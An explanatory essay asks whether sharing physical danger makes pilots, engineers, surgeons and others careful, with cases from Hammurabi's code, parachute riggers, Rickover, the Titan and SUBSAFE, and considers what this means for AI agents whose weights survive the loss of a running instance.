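# Does sharing the danger make people careful, and what follows for AI agents that cannot be harmed?

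## Pilots, surgeons and engineers: who shares the danger

Airline passengers trust their lives to a pilot they have usually never met, and many find it reassuring that the pilot is on the aircraft too. People in aviation call this "shared fate". Here, shared physical fate means that an accident that would injure or kill the people at risk would also injure or kill the person in control. The reassurance rests on the claim that people protect others better when the same actions also protect themselves.

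For most of the history of flight, nobody had to test whether sharing the danger makes pilots careful, because airliners could only be flown from on board. That is changing. In *Remote control*, Joslin, who teaches aeronautics at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, considers two plans that would separate the pilot from the passengers. One is an airliner with a single pilot on board and a second on the ground to take over if the first collapsed. The other is a small air taxi that carries passengers while a remote pilot flies it. In both, a crash could not harm the remote pilot deciding how much risk to accept. Joslin reports that numerous surveys have found travellers reluctant to board any aircraft without a pilot. The surveys are evidence of what passengers want, but other occupations give some reason to doubt that the passengers are right.

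### Three occupations

An airline pilot shares the danger on every flight because the job puts the pilot in the aircraft, so no law or custom was needed to require this.

A surgeon's mistake can kill the patient without physically harming the surgeon. Surgeons do run risks of their own, such as infection from a needle, but these are separate from the mistakes that kill patients. People still let surgeons operate on them, so either patients are making a mistake or something other than shared danger makes a surgeon worth trusting.

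Engineers fall in between, sharing the physical danger only if law, custom or personal choice arranges it. A bridge's designer may cross it every morning or live in another country, and even one who crosses it daily is among thousands using a structure whose faults may take decades to show. The people closest to the danger often did not make the decision. *Ancient Structural Failures and Modern Incarnations* (Dyrud, 2013) describes two stadium roofs that collapsed during construction after contractors removed the stabilising cables too early. At Husky Stadium in Seattle in 1987, some 40 steelworkers escaped because one of them noticed a buckled support, while the university's athletic director watched the collapse from his office. At Enschede in the Netherlands in 2011, two workers died and 14 were injured. On Dyrud's account, the engineer in charge was tied to such a collapse by legal responsibility.

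### Hammurabi's builder and the Roman arch

The most famous law making professionals share the danger of their work comes from Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon nearly four thousand years ago. In L. W. King's translation, in Fordham University's Ancient History Sourcebook, a builder is put to death if he builds a house badly and it falls and kills the owner. If it kills the owner's son, the builder's son is put to death. If it kills a slave, the builder must provide another. He must also pay for any ruined goods and rebuild the house at his own expense. A physician who kills a free patient while operating loses his hands, but if the patient is a slave, he only has to provide a replacement.

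Writers often cite Hammurabi's law on builders as the model of shared danger. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, call it "the best risk-management rule ever". But the builder does not share the physical danger, because he is elsewhere when the house collapses. He is punished only if other people find him, establish that he built it badly, and kill him. A collapsing wall can hurt anyone, whatever their fault or rank, whereas Hammurabi's penalties depend on both. The law created legal liability with a bodily penalty, which is only as effective as its enforcement. The Assyriologist C. H. W. Johns, in an essay that accompanies the translation, notes that no evidence survives about the carrying out of these death sentences. So we don't know whether the law made Babylonian houses safer.

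Hammurabi's code does not consistently reserve physical punishment for people whose work puts them in no danger. The builder faces such punishment, and his building does not endanger him. The sailor, who is on board, owes the owner only compensation if his carelessness wrecks a hired boat. But the shipbuilder stays ashore, and he too only has to repair a leaky boat at his own expense.

The Roman story is closer to real shared danger. In it, the engineer stood under each arch as builders set the last stone. *The Romans* (Allen, 2014), a chapter of a book on the history of mechanics, prints the story as an epigraph and credits it to Michael Armstrong, born in 1944. Modern writers repeat it, but no ancient source for it has come to light. The timing is also a little off, because a timber frame still holds up the other stones while masons set the last one. The danger comes when they remove the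 frame.

The little Roman evidence there is suggests that architects did not stand under their arches. In *On Architecture*, Vitruvius praises a law of the Greek city of Ephesus that made an architect pledge his property against his own cost estimate. If a public work overran, the treasury paid up to a quarter above the estimate, and the architect's property covered the rest. Vitruvius wishes Rome had such a law, and adds that Romans have "no law or customary practice" to compel careful planning. If he had known of colleagues standing under their arches, he might have mentioned it there. His silence is weak evidence, since his subject is cost and planning, and Dyrud observes that he shows almost no interest in public safety anywhere in his work.

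In AD 27 a wooden amphitheatre at Fidenae, near Rome, collapsed under its crowd. According to Smith's *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology*, Suetonius reported more than 20,000 dead, and Tacitus reported as many as 50,000 killed or injured. The builder, a former slave named Atilius, had neither set the foundations on solid ground nor fastened the timbers securely. The Romans banished him. The Senate then required firm foundations and, as Dyrud recounts, barred anyone worth less than 400,000 sesterces from putting up such buildings. As far as the record shows, nobody proposed that builders share the danger by sitting in the stands. The senators may have wanted builders with something to lose, or they may simply have distrusted poor men out for a profit.

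### What else restrains people

Hammurabi's builder and Vitruvius's architect both have "skin in the game", which means any personal exposure to the harm one's decisions can cause, whether to body, money or reputation. The phrase covers much more than shared physical danger. Taleb and Sandis count a surgeon's reputation as skin in the game, because a visible blunder lowers the surgeon's future earnings. That definition groups the surgeon with the pilot, who shares the passengers' physical danger. It is better to keep the two apart when asking what happens when nobody's body is at risk.

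All these arrangements address what economists call moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. Insurance is the standard example. A driver whose policy pays for every scratch may start parking in tighter spaces, without meaning any harm or even noticing the change. The problem gets worse when the person bearing the loss cannot see the risk, as when a buyer cannot inspect the foundations of a finished house.

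Legal liability and reputation both reduce moral hazard by making the person who caused a loss bear some of it, but they depend on someone finding out the cause. If a building falls after thirty years and no one can say why, its designer loses neither money nor clients. A pilot in a crash suffers the consequences even if investigators never learn what went wrong. Shared danger has this advantage over a lawsuit, which is why the intuition about pilots has some force.

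Professional rules work differently, since they govern what people do before anything has gone wrong. According to Dyrud, every current engineering code tells engineers to "hold paramount" the safety of the public. Such duties apply even to people who are in no physical danger themselves. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, makes recommendations in its *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026) on how far the duties of commercial pilots should also apply to remote pilots who carry passengers. Airline pilots on a panel described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* wanted drone pilots to have the mindset expected of a crew on board. They assumed that people can have this mindset while flying from the ground.

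The last restraint is concern for others. A surgeon may be careful because she does not want the patient to die. This concern is valuable because it needs no investigator or penalty, but people are reluctant to rely on it alone because it is hard to observe. For example, a passenger cannot tell from a safe landing whether the pilot was careful for the passengers' sake or his own.

### Four ways that exposure might work

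If sharing the danger does make operations safer, it could do so in at least four ways, which have different consequences for anyone hoping to make operations safe without sharing the danger.

The obvious mechanism is the incentive effect, in which exposure to danger makes a given person more careful. It works only if the person notices the danger, can do something about it, and wants to live. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountainside, and being on board himself did not stop him. Joslin treats that crash as the exception to the case for a pilot on board, since a remote pilot with the power to disable the cockpit controls might have prevented it. Ignorance also limits the incentive, because fear may make an engineer study harder but does not itself supply the missing knowledge. Dyrud cites a study by two Swiss researchers, Matousek and Schneider, of 800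 structural failures in which people died. They attributed 36 per cent to insufficient knowledge and 14 per cent to ignorance, carelessness and negligence.

Exposure to danger also has a filter effect, removing reckless people over time because their own accidents stop them. Taleb and Sandis give the example of the bad driver who is eventually removed from the road permanently. Death is an absorbing state in probability terms, meaning that nobody leaves it. The filter doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour, so it works even on people too foolish to be afraid. But it is slow, and it can harm others, as when a reckless pilot's fatal crash also kills the passengers.

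Hammurabi's laws show that a punishment can give people an incentive to be careful without filtering out bad performers. Executing a builder does both, since it frightens other builders and removes him from the trade. Executing his son frightens builders at least as much but leaves the bad builder in business. Cutting off a surgeon's hands is a filter, as is the milder rule that a judge whose decision proves wrong through his own fault pays twelve times the penalty he had set and never sits as a judge again. A filter can work without killing anyone, provided that some authority can identify the bad performers and has the power to remove them.

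Exposure can also help by putting people where they can sense danger. A pilot on board feels the vibration, hears a change in the engines and smells smoke. A remote pilot works mostly from screens with a limited field of view, and Joslin reports that the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, has objected to remote back-up pilots, arguing that they lack the full awareness of someone on board. The benefit here comes from the information, and the danger is incidental. Surgeons have the information without the danger, because they are in the room and can see the bleeding. Joslin suggests building shaking, engine noise and even the smell of fumes into ground stations to give remote pilots a "virtual shared fate", which would let them sense more while staying safe.

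Finally, someone who accepts a danger shows good faith, because he gives others a reason to think he believes the thing is safe. Taleb and Sandis want helicopter mechanics to be ready to take random flights in the machines they maintain. A mechanic's refusal would give passengers a reason to doubt that the helicopter is safe. The flights need to be random because otherwise a mechanic could maintain one helicopter well and always fly in that one.

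Sharing the danger signals sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Henry Winstanley, an English engraver and showman, built the first lighthouse on the Eddystone rocks, off the south-west coast of England, after two of his own ships had struck them. It creaked in its first severe storm, and he rebuilt it larger. According to the University of Houston's *Henry Winstanley*, he announced that he wished to be inside during the greatest storm there ever was. He was there in November 1703, when a hurricane swept the tower away. The Royal Society's *Winstanley’s Lighthouse on the Eddystone Rocks*, a catalogue entry for an engraving of the tower, records that five other men died with him. His good faith was beyond doubt, but anyone who trusted the tower because of it was still depending on his engineering.

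### What it would mean for an AI agent to share the danger

An AI agent is a computer program, built around an AI model, that works with some independence towards a goal people give it. The model produces an instruction, such as to run a program, send a message or change an aircraft's heading. Other software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next one. This continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can change things in the world without a person approving each step.

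The model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the file of learned numbers that defines it. Training adjusts these numbers, billions of them in a large model, until the outputs are good enough. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. The copy is just as good as the original, so it makes little sense to ask which is the real one.

An instance is one running copy of a model, working on one task. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once. They differ because each has its own record of the instructions and results it has received. Instances end constantly, usually because the work is done, and their operators do not regard this as an accident.

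A checkpoint is a saved state of a model or of its work, from which people can restart it. Developers save the weights at intervals during training so that they do not lose the whole run if hardware fails. Operators can also save an instance's record partway through a task. If something goes wrong later, they can restart from that record, and the new run will contain no trace of what happened after the save.

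If an AI agent running on an airliner's onboard computer crashed the plane, the passengers would die, and the crash would destroy the computer and end one instance of the agent. The weights would survive in the company's data centre and on every other aircraft in the fleet, and if the airliner had been transmitting checkpoints, engineers could start a new instance from a few seconds before the impact. The crash would therefore destroy the agent only if "the agent" means the instance. The same weights would still be flying other passengers that afternoon, with whatever fault in them caused the crash.

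## The case that shared danger is the best safeguard

How much it matters that an AI model's weights survive a crash depends on how much a human pilot's mortality contributes to safety. Taleb, who studies risk at New York University, and Sandis, a philosopher, think that this kind of exposure contributes a great deal. They propose that, in every setting, anyone whose actions might harm other people must stand to suffer some damage too. They defend this rule partly as a matter of fairness, but they also claim that no other method of managing risk can replace it where operators can hide dangers.

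### Dangers that an inspector cannot find

Taleb and Sandis point out that the foundations are the best place for a builder to save money on a house. An inspector has to look everywhere, while the builder only has to know about one weak spot. People who run risky activities on others' behalf have a similar advantage. They may be no better than an inspector at estimating how likely a disaster is, but they know which disasters would leave them unharmed, and therefore where they can cut corners without endangering themselves.

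Judging operators by their results works badly when a few rare events cause most of the harm. Taleb and Sandis call a domain "fat-tailed" if its largest single event can be about as large as all the others combined. For losses that follow the popular eighty-twenty pattern, in which a fifth of the events account for four fifths of the total, they calculate that more than 90% of results will look better than the true average. An owner who checks ten years of accounts will therefore typically find about nine with losses below that average.

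They argue that calculating the danger from a model is not much safer, because small errors in the model's settings can change the answer enormously. They mention the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which melted down after a tsunami in 2011, and say that such errors can turn a chance of one in a million into one in 50. Those figures are better read as an illustration than as an estimate, but the general point is sound, because there are too few past disasters to check the model against.

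### How an operator can profit from a losing scheme

Taleb and Sandis build a small mathematical model of this. An operator collects a share of each period's profit until a bad enough result ends the arrangement, and he never pays anything back.

A scheme might earn $1 million with a probability of 99% each year and lose $150 million with a probability of 1%. On average it would lose $510,000 a year, because 0.99 × $1 million − 0.01 × $150 million = −$0.51 million. Its operator could take 20% of the gains and none of the losses, or 20% of both.

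| | Operator shares gains only | Operator shares gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's result in a good year | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Operator's result in a disaster year | 0 | −30 |
| Operator's yearly average | +0.198 | −0.102 |
| Owners' yearly average | −0.708 | −0.408 |

The scheme is equally bad in both columns, but the operator in the left-hand column gains from it and wants to continue, while the operator in the right-hand column loses money on average and has a reason to stop.

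The owners will probably not find out in time that their scheme is dangerous. With a 1% yearly risk of disaster, the chance of 20 years without one is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A much safer scheme, with a yearly risk of 0.1%, would go 20 years without a disaster 98% of the time. An owner who began by thinking he was equally likely to have bought either scheme should still, after 20 years without a disaster, put the chance that he owns the dangerous one at about 45%.

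The same can happen in flying. A pilot who skips a check saves ten minutes and almost always lands safely, so anyone who sees only his arrival times will think he is unusually good at his job.

Taleb and Sandis show that the operator's total expected pay is roughly g × W × p / (1 − p), where g is his share of the gains, W is the average gain in a good year and p is the chance of a good year. The formula does not include the size of the disaster, so his expected pay is the same whether a disaster costs the owners 150 or 15,000. He can expect to earn more if bad years are rarer, even if he achieves this by making them so severe that the owners lose overall.

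For example, suppose a sound scheme earns 1 in nine years out of ten and loses 3 in the tenth, for an average gain of 0.6 a year. Under the formula, its operator earns 1.8 in total before his first bad year ends the job, compared with 19.8 for the ruinous scheme. These totals assume that he carries on until the disaster arrives, which for a one-in-a-hundred event could take longer than a working life. Over a 20-year career the figures are about 1.6 and 3.6, so the ruinous scheme still pays more than twice as much.

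Success can also make the eventual disaster bigger, because owners give more money to operators with good records. If they raise the stake by 10% after every good year, the ruinous scheme pays its operator about 10 over 20 years, and a disaster in the final year costs 917 rather than 150. Taleb and Sandis give the example of IndyMac, an American mortgage lender that kept taking on more risk while it had no losses, then failed in the subprime crisis.

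Making the operator share the losses fixes the incentive only if he can pay. His 20% of a loss of 150 is 30, which is 150 years of his usual pay. If bankruptcy capped his loss below 19.8, the scheme would again be worth running for him. Shared physical danger avoids this problem, since a pilot can die in a crash however little money he has. But a pilot's own danger is the same whether he is carrying one passenger or 500.

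The claim that good records can hide danger also makes the theory harder to test. *The Probability Conflation* (2023) replies to a group, including Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, that had challenged Taleb and his co-authors to disclose how well their own strategies for insuring against rare losses had performed. It argues that trading records are not like points in a soccer game, particularly when they can hide rare risks. This is consistent with the earlier argument, but if 20 clean years are little evidence that a scheme is safe, they are also little evidence that shared danger has kept an occupation safe. Where disasters are very rare, the case for the rule has to rest mostly on reasoning about incentives.

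### How long the filter takes

Taleb and Sandis complain that economists study how losses deter people but neglect how losses force people out. They think exposure to losses stops two kinds of dangerous operator at different speeds. Crooks who hide risks on purpose stop quickly because hiding risks no longer benefits them. People fooled by luck do not know they are dangerous, so exposure stops them only in the long term, by forcing them out when they fail.

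Fatal accidents can take a very long time to remove most of the reckless people from an occupation. Suppose an occupation starts with 100 careful pilots, who each have a 0.1% chance of dying in a crash in any year, and 100 reckless ones, whose chance is 2%. After 20 years, about 98 careful pilots and 67 reckless ones are still alive. Reckless pilots have gone from 50% of the group to about 40%, after roughly 35 fatal crashes. At these death rates, their share would fall to 10% about 114 years after the start.

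Real occupations also keep hiring. If equal numbers of careful and reckless pilots join every year and the survivors retire after 20 years, about 46% of working pilots at any time will be reckless, so the higher death rate among reckless pilots barely changes the risk to passengers.

The filter works much faster when the danger is high. If reckless pilots had a 10% chance of dying each year, they would make up about 11% of the survivors after 20 years. If the chance were 20%, they would make up only about 1%. So the filter might explain why old bush pilots and mountaineers tend to be careful. It cannot explain much about modern airlines, because people would not fly with an airline dangerous enough for the filter to work quickly.

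### Parachute riggers

Some organisations already apply a version of the rule. In the US Army, riggers, the soldiers who pack and repair parachutes, have to jump with parachutes they packed themselves. Clemenko (2019), in *Riggers are the Foundation for Every Parachute in the U.S. Army*, reports how one Army Reserve officer does this. At any time he can tag a parachute with the name of the rigger packing it, and the rigger then uses it on the next jump. The officer describes this as a way to keep honesty and integrity in the profession. Taleb and Sandis want almost exactly this for helicopter mechanics.

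Riggers do not always jump with a randomly chosen parachute. *Riggers practice parachute packing quality control* (Carter, 2011) describes a Texas unit whose riggers jump every quarter. On one occasion they spent the days beforehand packing the parachutes they were going to use, so they knew which ones their own lives would depend on. Jumping gave them confidence and showed other soldiers that they trusted their own skill, but it gave them less reason to take care over the parachutes they would never wear than a random choice would have.

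Even with random selection, a rigger bears very little of the danger. A rigger who packed 500 parachutes a year and jumped with four of them would leave more than 99% of any risk to other people. The custom may still work well, because it gives the rigger a vivid reason to be careful and because a badly packed parachute fails at once, with little doubt about who packed it. This makes parachutes a fairly easy case for the rule, unlike the slow, hidden dangers that Taleb and Sandis worry about most.

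The army does not rely on the custom alone either. Air University's *Army Parachute Riggers Strive for Safe Landings* lists 13 checks on each parachute before anyone may jump with it. DVIDS, the US military's media service, quotes a supervisor whose riggers jump at least once a quarter and who inspects 10% of their work every month. Because the army combines jumping with inspections, nobody can tell from its safety record how much the jumping adds.

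### Admiral Rickover at sea

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than 30 years, went along on nearly every new nuclear submarine's first trials at sea. *Sea Trials* (2019), a blog post by theleansubmariner, a veteran of those trials, quotes a passage about them from an official history by Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan. Senior managers and engineers from the shipyard and some of the contractors' staff also sailed on the trials. The danger was small but real. When the crew of the USS Triton practised an emergency reversal underwater, the submarine began to oscillate and sink by the stern before they regained control.

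Being on board did not make Rickover cautious. On one trial, an engineering officer thought a steam leak would get worse at full power. Rickover disagreed, sent everyone else out of the area and sat watching the leak while the trial continued. On another, water appeared between the two hatches that led to the deck, and the captain was reluctant to dive. Rickover was sure the cause was a wrongly set valve. He took a flashlight and climbed into the space between the hatches, where nobody could have reached him until the submarine surfaced, and the captain took it down.

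Rickover proved his point about the hatch, but he and the captain had disagreed about whether to go on even though they were in the same danger on the same submarine. Rickover used the extra danger to himself to win the argument. Someone equally confident but with worse judgement could have done the same and been just as persuasive. The historians think he wanted to teach the crew that their lives depended on their work, and they credit his presence with instilling an attitude that a thousand letters could not have produced. If so, the trials were valuable as an example to others, which is a different benefit from making the person in danger more careful.

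Rickover himself did not claim that any one practice explained the programme's record. In May 1979, two months after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that people were always disappointed to learn he had no simple gimmick, and that picking out one element as the key would not work (Rickover 1979, *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*). He thought the reactors were safe because of conservative engineering. For example, he had often refused to make submarines lighter by cutting their radiation shielding. Removing 100 tons would have made a typical submarine only 2% lighter and exposed its crew to ten times as much radiation. He made those decisions for crews who would spend far longer beside the reactor than he would.

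Rickover was also risking his career. According to the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), he had made so many enemies that even a small nuclear accident would have given them an excuse to get rid of him. That threat applied to every reactor every day, while he was in physical danger only during the trials. If being exposed to risk did make him careful, the risk to his career may have influenced him more than the risk to his life.

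### The regulator who flew the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. In June 2020 the agency's head, Steve Dickson, who was a pilot, told a Senate hearing that he would fly the aircraft before it returned to service, and that he would have to be satisfied that he would put his own family on it (FAA, 2020). That September he flew it for two hours, after completing the new training the agency was proposing for pilots.

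One flight is a weak safeguard of the kind Taleb and Sandis have in mind. Suppose the redesigned aircraft still had a flaw that would crash one flight in 100,000, an intolerable rate for an airliner. Dickson would have had a one in 100,000 chance of dying, and his flight would almost certainly have ended safely without revealing the flaw. Airline crews and passengers would then have faced the same danger on every flight for years.

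The flight also tested the changes to the flight control system in a number of scenarios, and Dickson said he wanted to experience the handling first-hand. It showed the public that he was willing to fly in an aircraft he might approve. But he was careful not to present it as proof of safety. In the FAA's text of his remarks after the flight, he says it was separate from the official certification process, which was still under way.

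### What Taleb and Sandis concede

Taleb and Sandis claim only that exposure is necessary for controlling hidden risks, and say it may not be sufficient. They mention research by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate on overconfident chief executives, who invest heavily in their own companies and may take more risk as a result. This is a serious exception, because it means that greater exposure can go with greater danger. Taleb and Sandis reply that executives who misunderstand risk are at least more likely to ruin themselves. That reply relies on the filter to remove such executives, and the company's other investors could be ruined in the meantime.

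The rule also does not require people to always use what they make. A barber cannot cut his own hair, and someone who makes a cancer drug should not take it unless he has cancer. Taleb and Sandis say that people should use their own product only when called on to use it. For a surgeon, this seems to mean being willing to have the operation in her own hospital if she ever needed it. That is reassuring to know, but it puts her in no danger while she is well.

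The exposure does not have to be physical either. Taleb and Sandis cite a problem raised in the Talmud's discussion of "an eye for an eye". If the rule were applied literally, a blind man could blind other people with impunity. They conclude that the penalty can be of a different kind, such as money, as long as it is severe enough to deter. On this view, a remote pilot who would lose her savings after a crash could satisfy the rule without boarding the aircraft.

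When decision-makers cannot be exposed to the harm their errors cause, Taleb and Sandis recommend changing the system so that errors have smaller consequences. They have government in mind, and prefer small municipalities where officials feel ashamed of mistakes that hurt their neighbours, but the advice would apply just as well to a machine that nobody can punish. They add that some people should never make certain decisions when a failure could bring down a whole system.

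### Does reputation count?

Counting reputation as exposure lets the thesis cover surgeons, who would otherwise be an obvious counterexample. They don't share their patients' danger, but their reputations are at stake.

Almost every professional has a reputation, so if an occupation turns out to be safe without shared physical danger, a defender of the rule can say that its members were exposed all along because their careers were at stake. The claim that exposure is necessary then becomes very hard to refute, and it doesn't help passengers judge whether they need a pilot on board.

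Taleb and Sandis say that reputation fails as a safeguard when the gains from taking a risk outweigh it, or when people can shift the blame because the harm is delayed or hard to trace. This makes the thesis more specific, but it also shifts the focus from shared danger to whether the consequences reliably reach the person who took the risk. Shared physical danger is only one way to make sure they do. If investigators can usually establish why an airliner crashed, a remote pilot's career is at stake on every flight, and the model gives no special reason to insist that her life should be too. The argument for bodily danger is stronger where harm appears late or nobody can tell who caused it, but in such cases the person responsible is often unlikely to be there when the harm occurs, as when a house has weak foundations.

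The moral part of the argument does not depend on whether shared danger makes people careful. Taleb and Sandis think it is wrong to keep the benefits of a risk while passing the harm to someone else, and that a reckless driver who happens to kill nobody is morally as bad as one who kills someone. A passenger could accept that a remote pilot is exactly as careful as one on board and still feel that the arrangement is unfair. That unfairness is a reason to object, but it is not evidence that the flight is less safe.

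## The case that training, procedure and accountability do the work

Taleb and Sandis concede that exposure to danger may not be enough to make people safe. A rival view credits training, set procedures and accountability with most of the safety that passengers associate with shared danger. Accountability here means that someone else checks the work and can reject it. An airliner has all of these as well as a pilot who would die in a crash, so its safety record cannot show which matters most. Better evidence comes from people who have accidents despite sharing the danger, and from people who take care without sharing it.

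### Private pilots and airline pilots

A private pilot in a small aeroplane risks dying in a crash just as an airline captain does. American statistics count the two kinds of flying separately. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Statistical Reviews*, "general aviation" covers all civil flying except airlines and smaller commuter and charter services, and most of it is non-commercial.

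The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* puts the preliminary 2024 rate for general aviation at 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, with 300 deaths on board. Scheduled airlines had a rate of 0.0 and no deaths on board.

A ratio cannot be calculated from a year with no fatal airline accidents, so the comparison needs a longer period. AeroSafety World's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) reports that the fatal accident rate for American passenger and cargo airlines had fallen since 2001 to 0.006 per 100,000 hours, or one every 16.3 million hours. The general aviation rate of 0.721 is about 120 times as high, though the two figures come from different years and estimates for general aviation vary. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives a lower estimate, as does AviationPros' *AOPA Air Safety Institute Releases 36th Richard G. McSpadden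 Report*, which covers work by the main association of American private pilots. The most recent estimate is in General Aviation News' *General Aviation Fatal Accident Rate Drops So Far in 2026* (2026).

| Source | Period | General aviation, fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Multiple of the airline rate of 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Safety Council | 2024, preliminary | 0.721 | 120 |
| FAA | Fiscal year 2024, estimate | 0.68 | 113 |
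| AviationPros | 2024 | 0.57 | 95 |
| General Aviation News | October 2025 to 24 August 2026, estimate | 0.52 | 87 |

By any of these estimates, an hour of general aviation is about a hundred times as likely to involve a fatal accident as an hour of airline flying.

The pilots' behaviour does not explain all of the difference in safety between airlines and private flying. Airliners have better engines and instruments than most private aircraft, and they can climb above weather that a small propeller aircraft has to fly through. They also make longer flights, so they spend a smaller share of their flying time taking off and landing, when accidents are more likely. The law requires airlines to have a second pilot in the cockpit and to follow stricter rules on maintenance and training.

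Some of these differences, such as a second pilot, a maintenance schedule and regular simulator tests, are procedures of the kind that, on the rival view, keep people safe. Others, such as jet engines, are not. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap each difference explains, but it does show that safety can differ enormously even when pilots share the danger. An airline captain who flies her own small aeroplane at the weekend has as much to lose as she does at work, but she has no co-pilot to notice her mistakes.

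Private pilots often get into trouble that they had strong reason to avoid. The FAA ranks controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, fourth among the causes of fatal accidents, and accidental flight into bad weather fifth. Engine and related failures rank second, but AviationPros reports that about 70% of the 902 accidents in non-commercial aeroplanes in 2024 were related to the pilot.

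Flying has also become safer without any change in what pilots stand to lose. By the FAA's figures, the fatal accident rate in general aviation fell 28%, from 0.95 in fiscal year 2019 to an estimated 0.68 in 2024. The agency also credits its weather cameras in Alaska with an 85% reduction in weather-related accidents between 2007 and 2014. The cameras let pilots see conditions along a route before they leave. Other things may have changed in Alaska over those years, but the agency's figure fits the idea that the pilots already wanted to stay alive and lacked information.

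Airline pilots cannot protect themselves against every danger. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* records the finding that the airspace's design posed an intolerable risk. Taleb and Sandis could fairly point out that the airspace's designers were not flying through it. But the pilots' own exposure to the danger did not solve the problem, and the proposed remedy was to change the airspace.

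### The designer aboard the Titan

A designer who rides in his own vessel is much closer to what Taleb and Sandis recommend. In June 2023 the Titan, a small submersible taking paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, imploded and killed all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive of its operator, OceanGate. Rush had designed the Titan and was piloting it.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced the report on the loss of the Titan. According to WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO*, the investigators found that Rush, OceanGate's CEO, had ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations. PortNews reports that they also found that the Titan's carbon-fibre hull was not certified, that OceanGate did not investigate structural anomalies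 from earlier dives, that it stored the vessel between seasons in conditions that probably weakened it, and that its culture suppressed safety concerns raised by staff.

Rush was risking his own life, and he was one of the few people who could cancel the dive. But his willingness to get in suggests he thought the hull was sound enough. His company had warnings that it was not, and risking his life gave him no better way to judge them. His presence may also have reassured the passengers, as Winstanley's would have reassured anyone in his lighthouse.

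An outside inspector could have stopped the dive by refusing to certify the hull, without having to persuade Rush that he was in danger. The U.S. Coast Guard made 17 safety recommendations to strengthen oversight.

The Titan is one vessel, and it became famous because it failed, so it cannot show how many designers have been more careful because they planned to ride along. The filter effect eventually removed a reckless designer, but the accident that killed him also killed four other people.

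### What changed after the Thresher

The US Navy's submarines allow a comparison over time, because their crews shared the danger both before and after a change in the rules. On 10 April 1963 the USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank during a deep-dive test after nine months of repairs and modifications in a shipyard. All 129 people aboard died. The U.S. Navy describes them as crew and shipyard personnel, so some people from the yard that had just worked on the submarine had risked their lives on it, much as shipyard staff did on Rickover's trials.

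Navy investigators suspected that seawater had leaked through a pipe joint in the submarine Thresher and that the reactor had then shut down, according to the National Security Journal. Volunteers who studied the released inquiry papers for the U.S. Naval Institute link the apparent cause to an increase in the submarine's operating depth. Someone willing to sail in the Thresher could still have had no way to see a weak joint inside a finished pipe.

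According to the Naval Submarine League, the Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could go, ordered a court of inquiry that same night, and set up a board to review the design. Two months after the loss, the Navy began the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, which certifies that a submarine can keep the sea out and recover if it floods.

According to NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for building and maintaining ships, submarine certification covers design, materials, fabrication and testing, and at each step someone has to collect, review and approve records. The Navy keeps these records for the submarine's whole life. It can trace a material to its original manufacture, and sometimes to the quarry the metal came from. An inspector can therefore check whether a part is the right one without waiting for it to fail.

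The submarine safety criterion also changed 37 times over the next 11 years, according to Navy testimony published by SpaceRef, before the Navy put the requirements into a manual in 1974.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. No submarine with SUBSAFE certification has sunk. The Scorpion was not certified, and NAVSEA gives the cause of its loss as unknown.

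The record before 1963 makes the change look a little bigger than it was. Many of the 16 were early boats or sank during the Second World War, and only three sank after it, including the Thresher. But even at that postwar rate of three losses in about 18 years, roughly ten more would have sunk by 2026. Better technology and training probably prevented some of those losses, so SUBSAFE does not explain the whole improvement. Shared danger explains very little of it, because the crews had shared the danger all along and the people reviewing the records could work safely ashore.

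### Surgeons and their checklists

Surgery tests the opposite case, because a patient's complications do not injure the surgeon. If people had to share the danger to be careful, it should be hard to make surgery safer without endangering the surgeon.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) suggested that a single page of checks could make surgery safer. The study tested a World Health Organization list of 19 items that surgical teams went through aloud, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. It compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, in eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. All were aged 16 or over and having operations other than heart surgery. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. At the earlier death rate, the second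 group would have had about 59 deaths instead of about 32.

Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt checklists, which let researchers see what happened in ordinary use. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted one (109,341 operations in total) with the three months after (106,370). The risk of death, adjusted for differences between patients, went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily have been chance. Complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. If the checklist had cut deaths by as large a fraction as in the 2009 study, the death rate would have fallen to about 0.38%.

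Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, without a control group. Any other improvement over the same months could therefore look like an effect of the checklist, which is a particular worry for the smaller study with the dramatic result. Ontario's patients also had much lower rates of death and complications before the checklist, so there may have been less for it to prevent.

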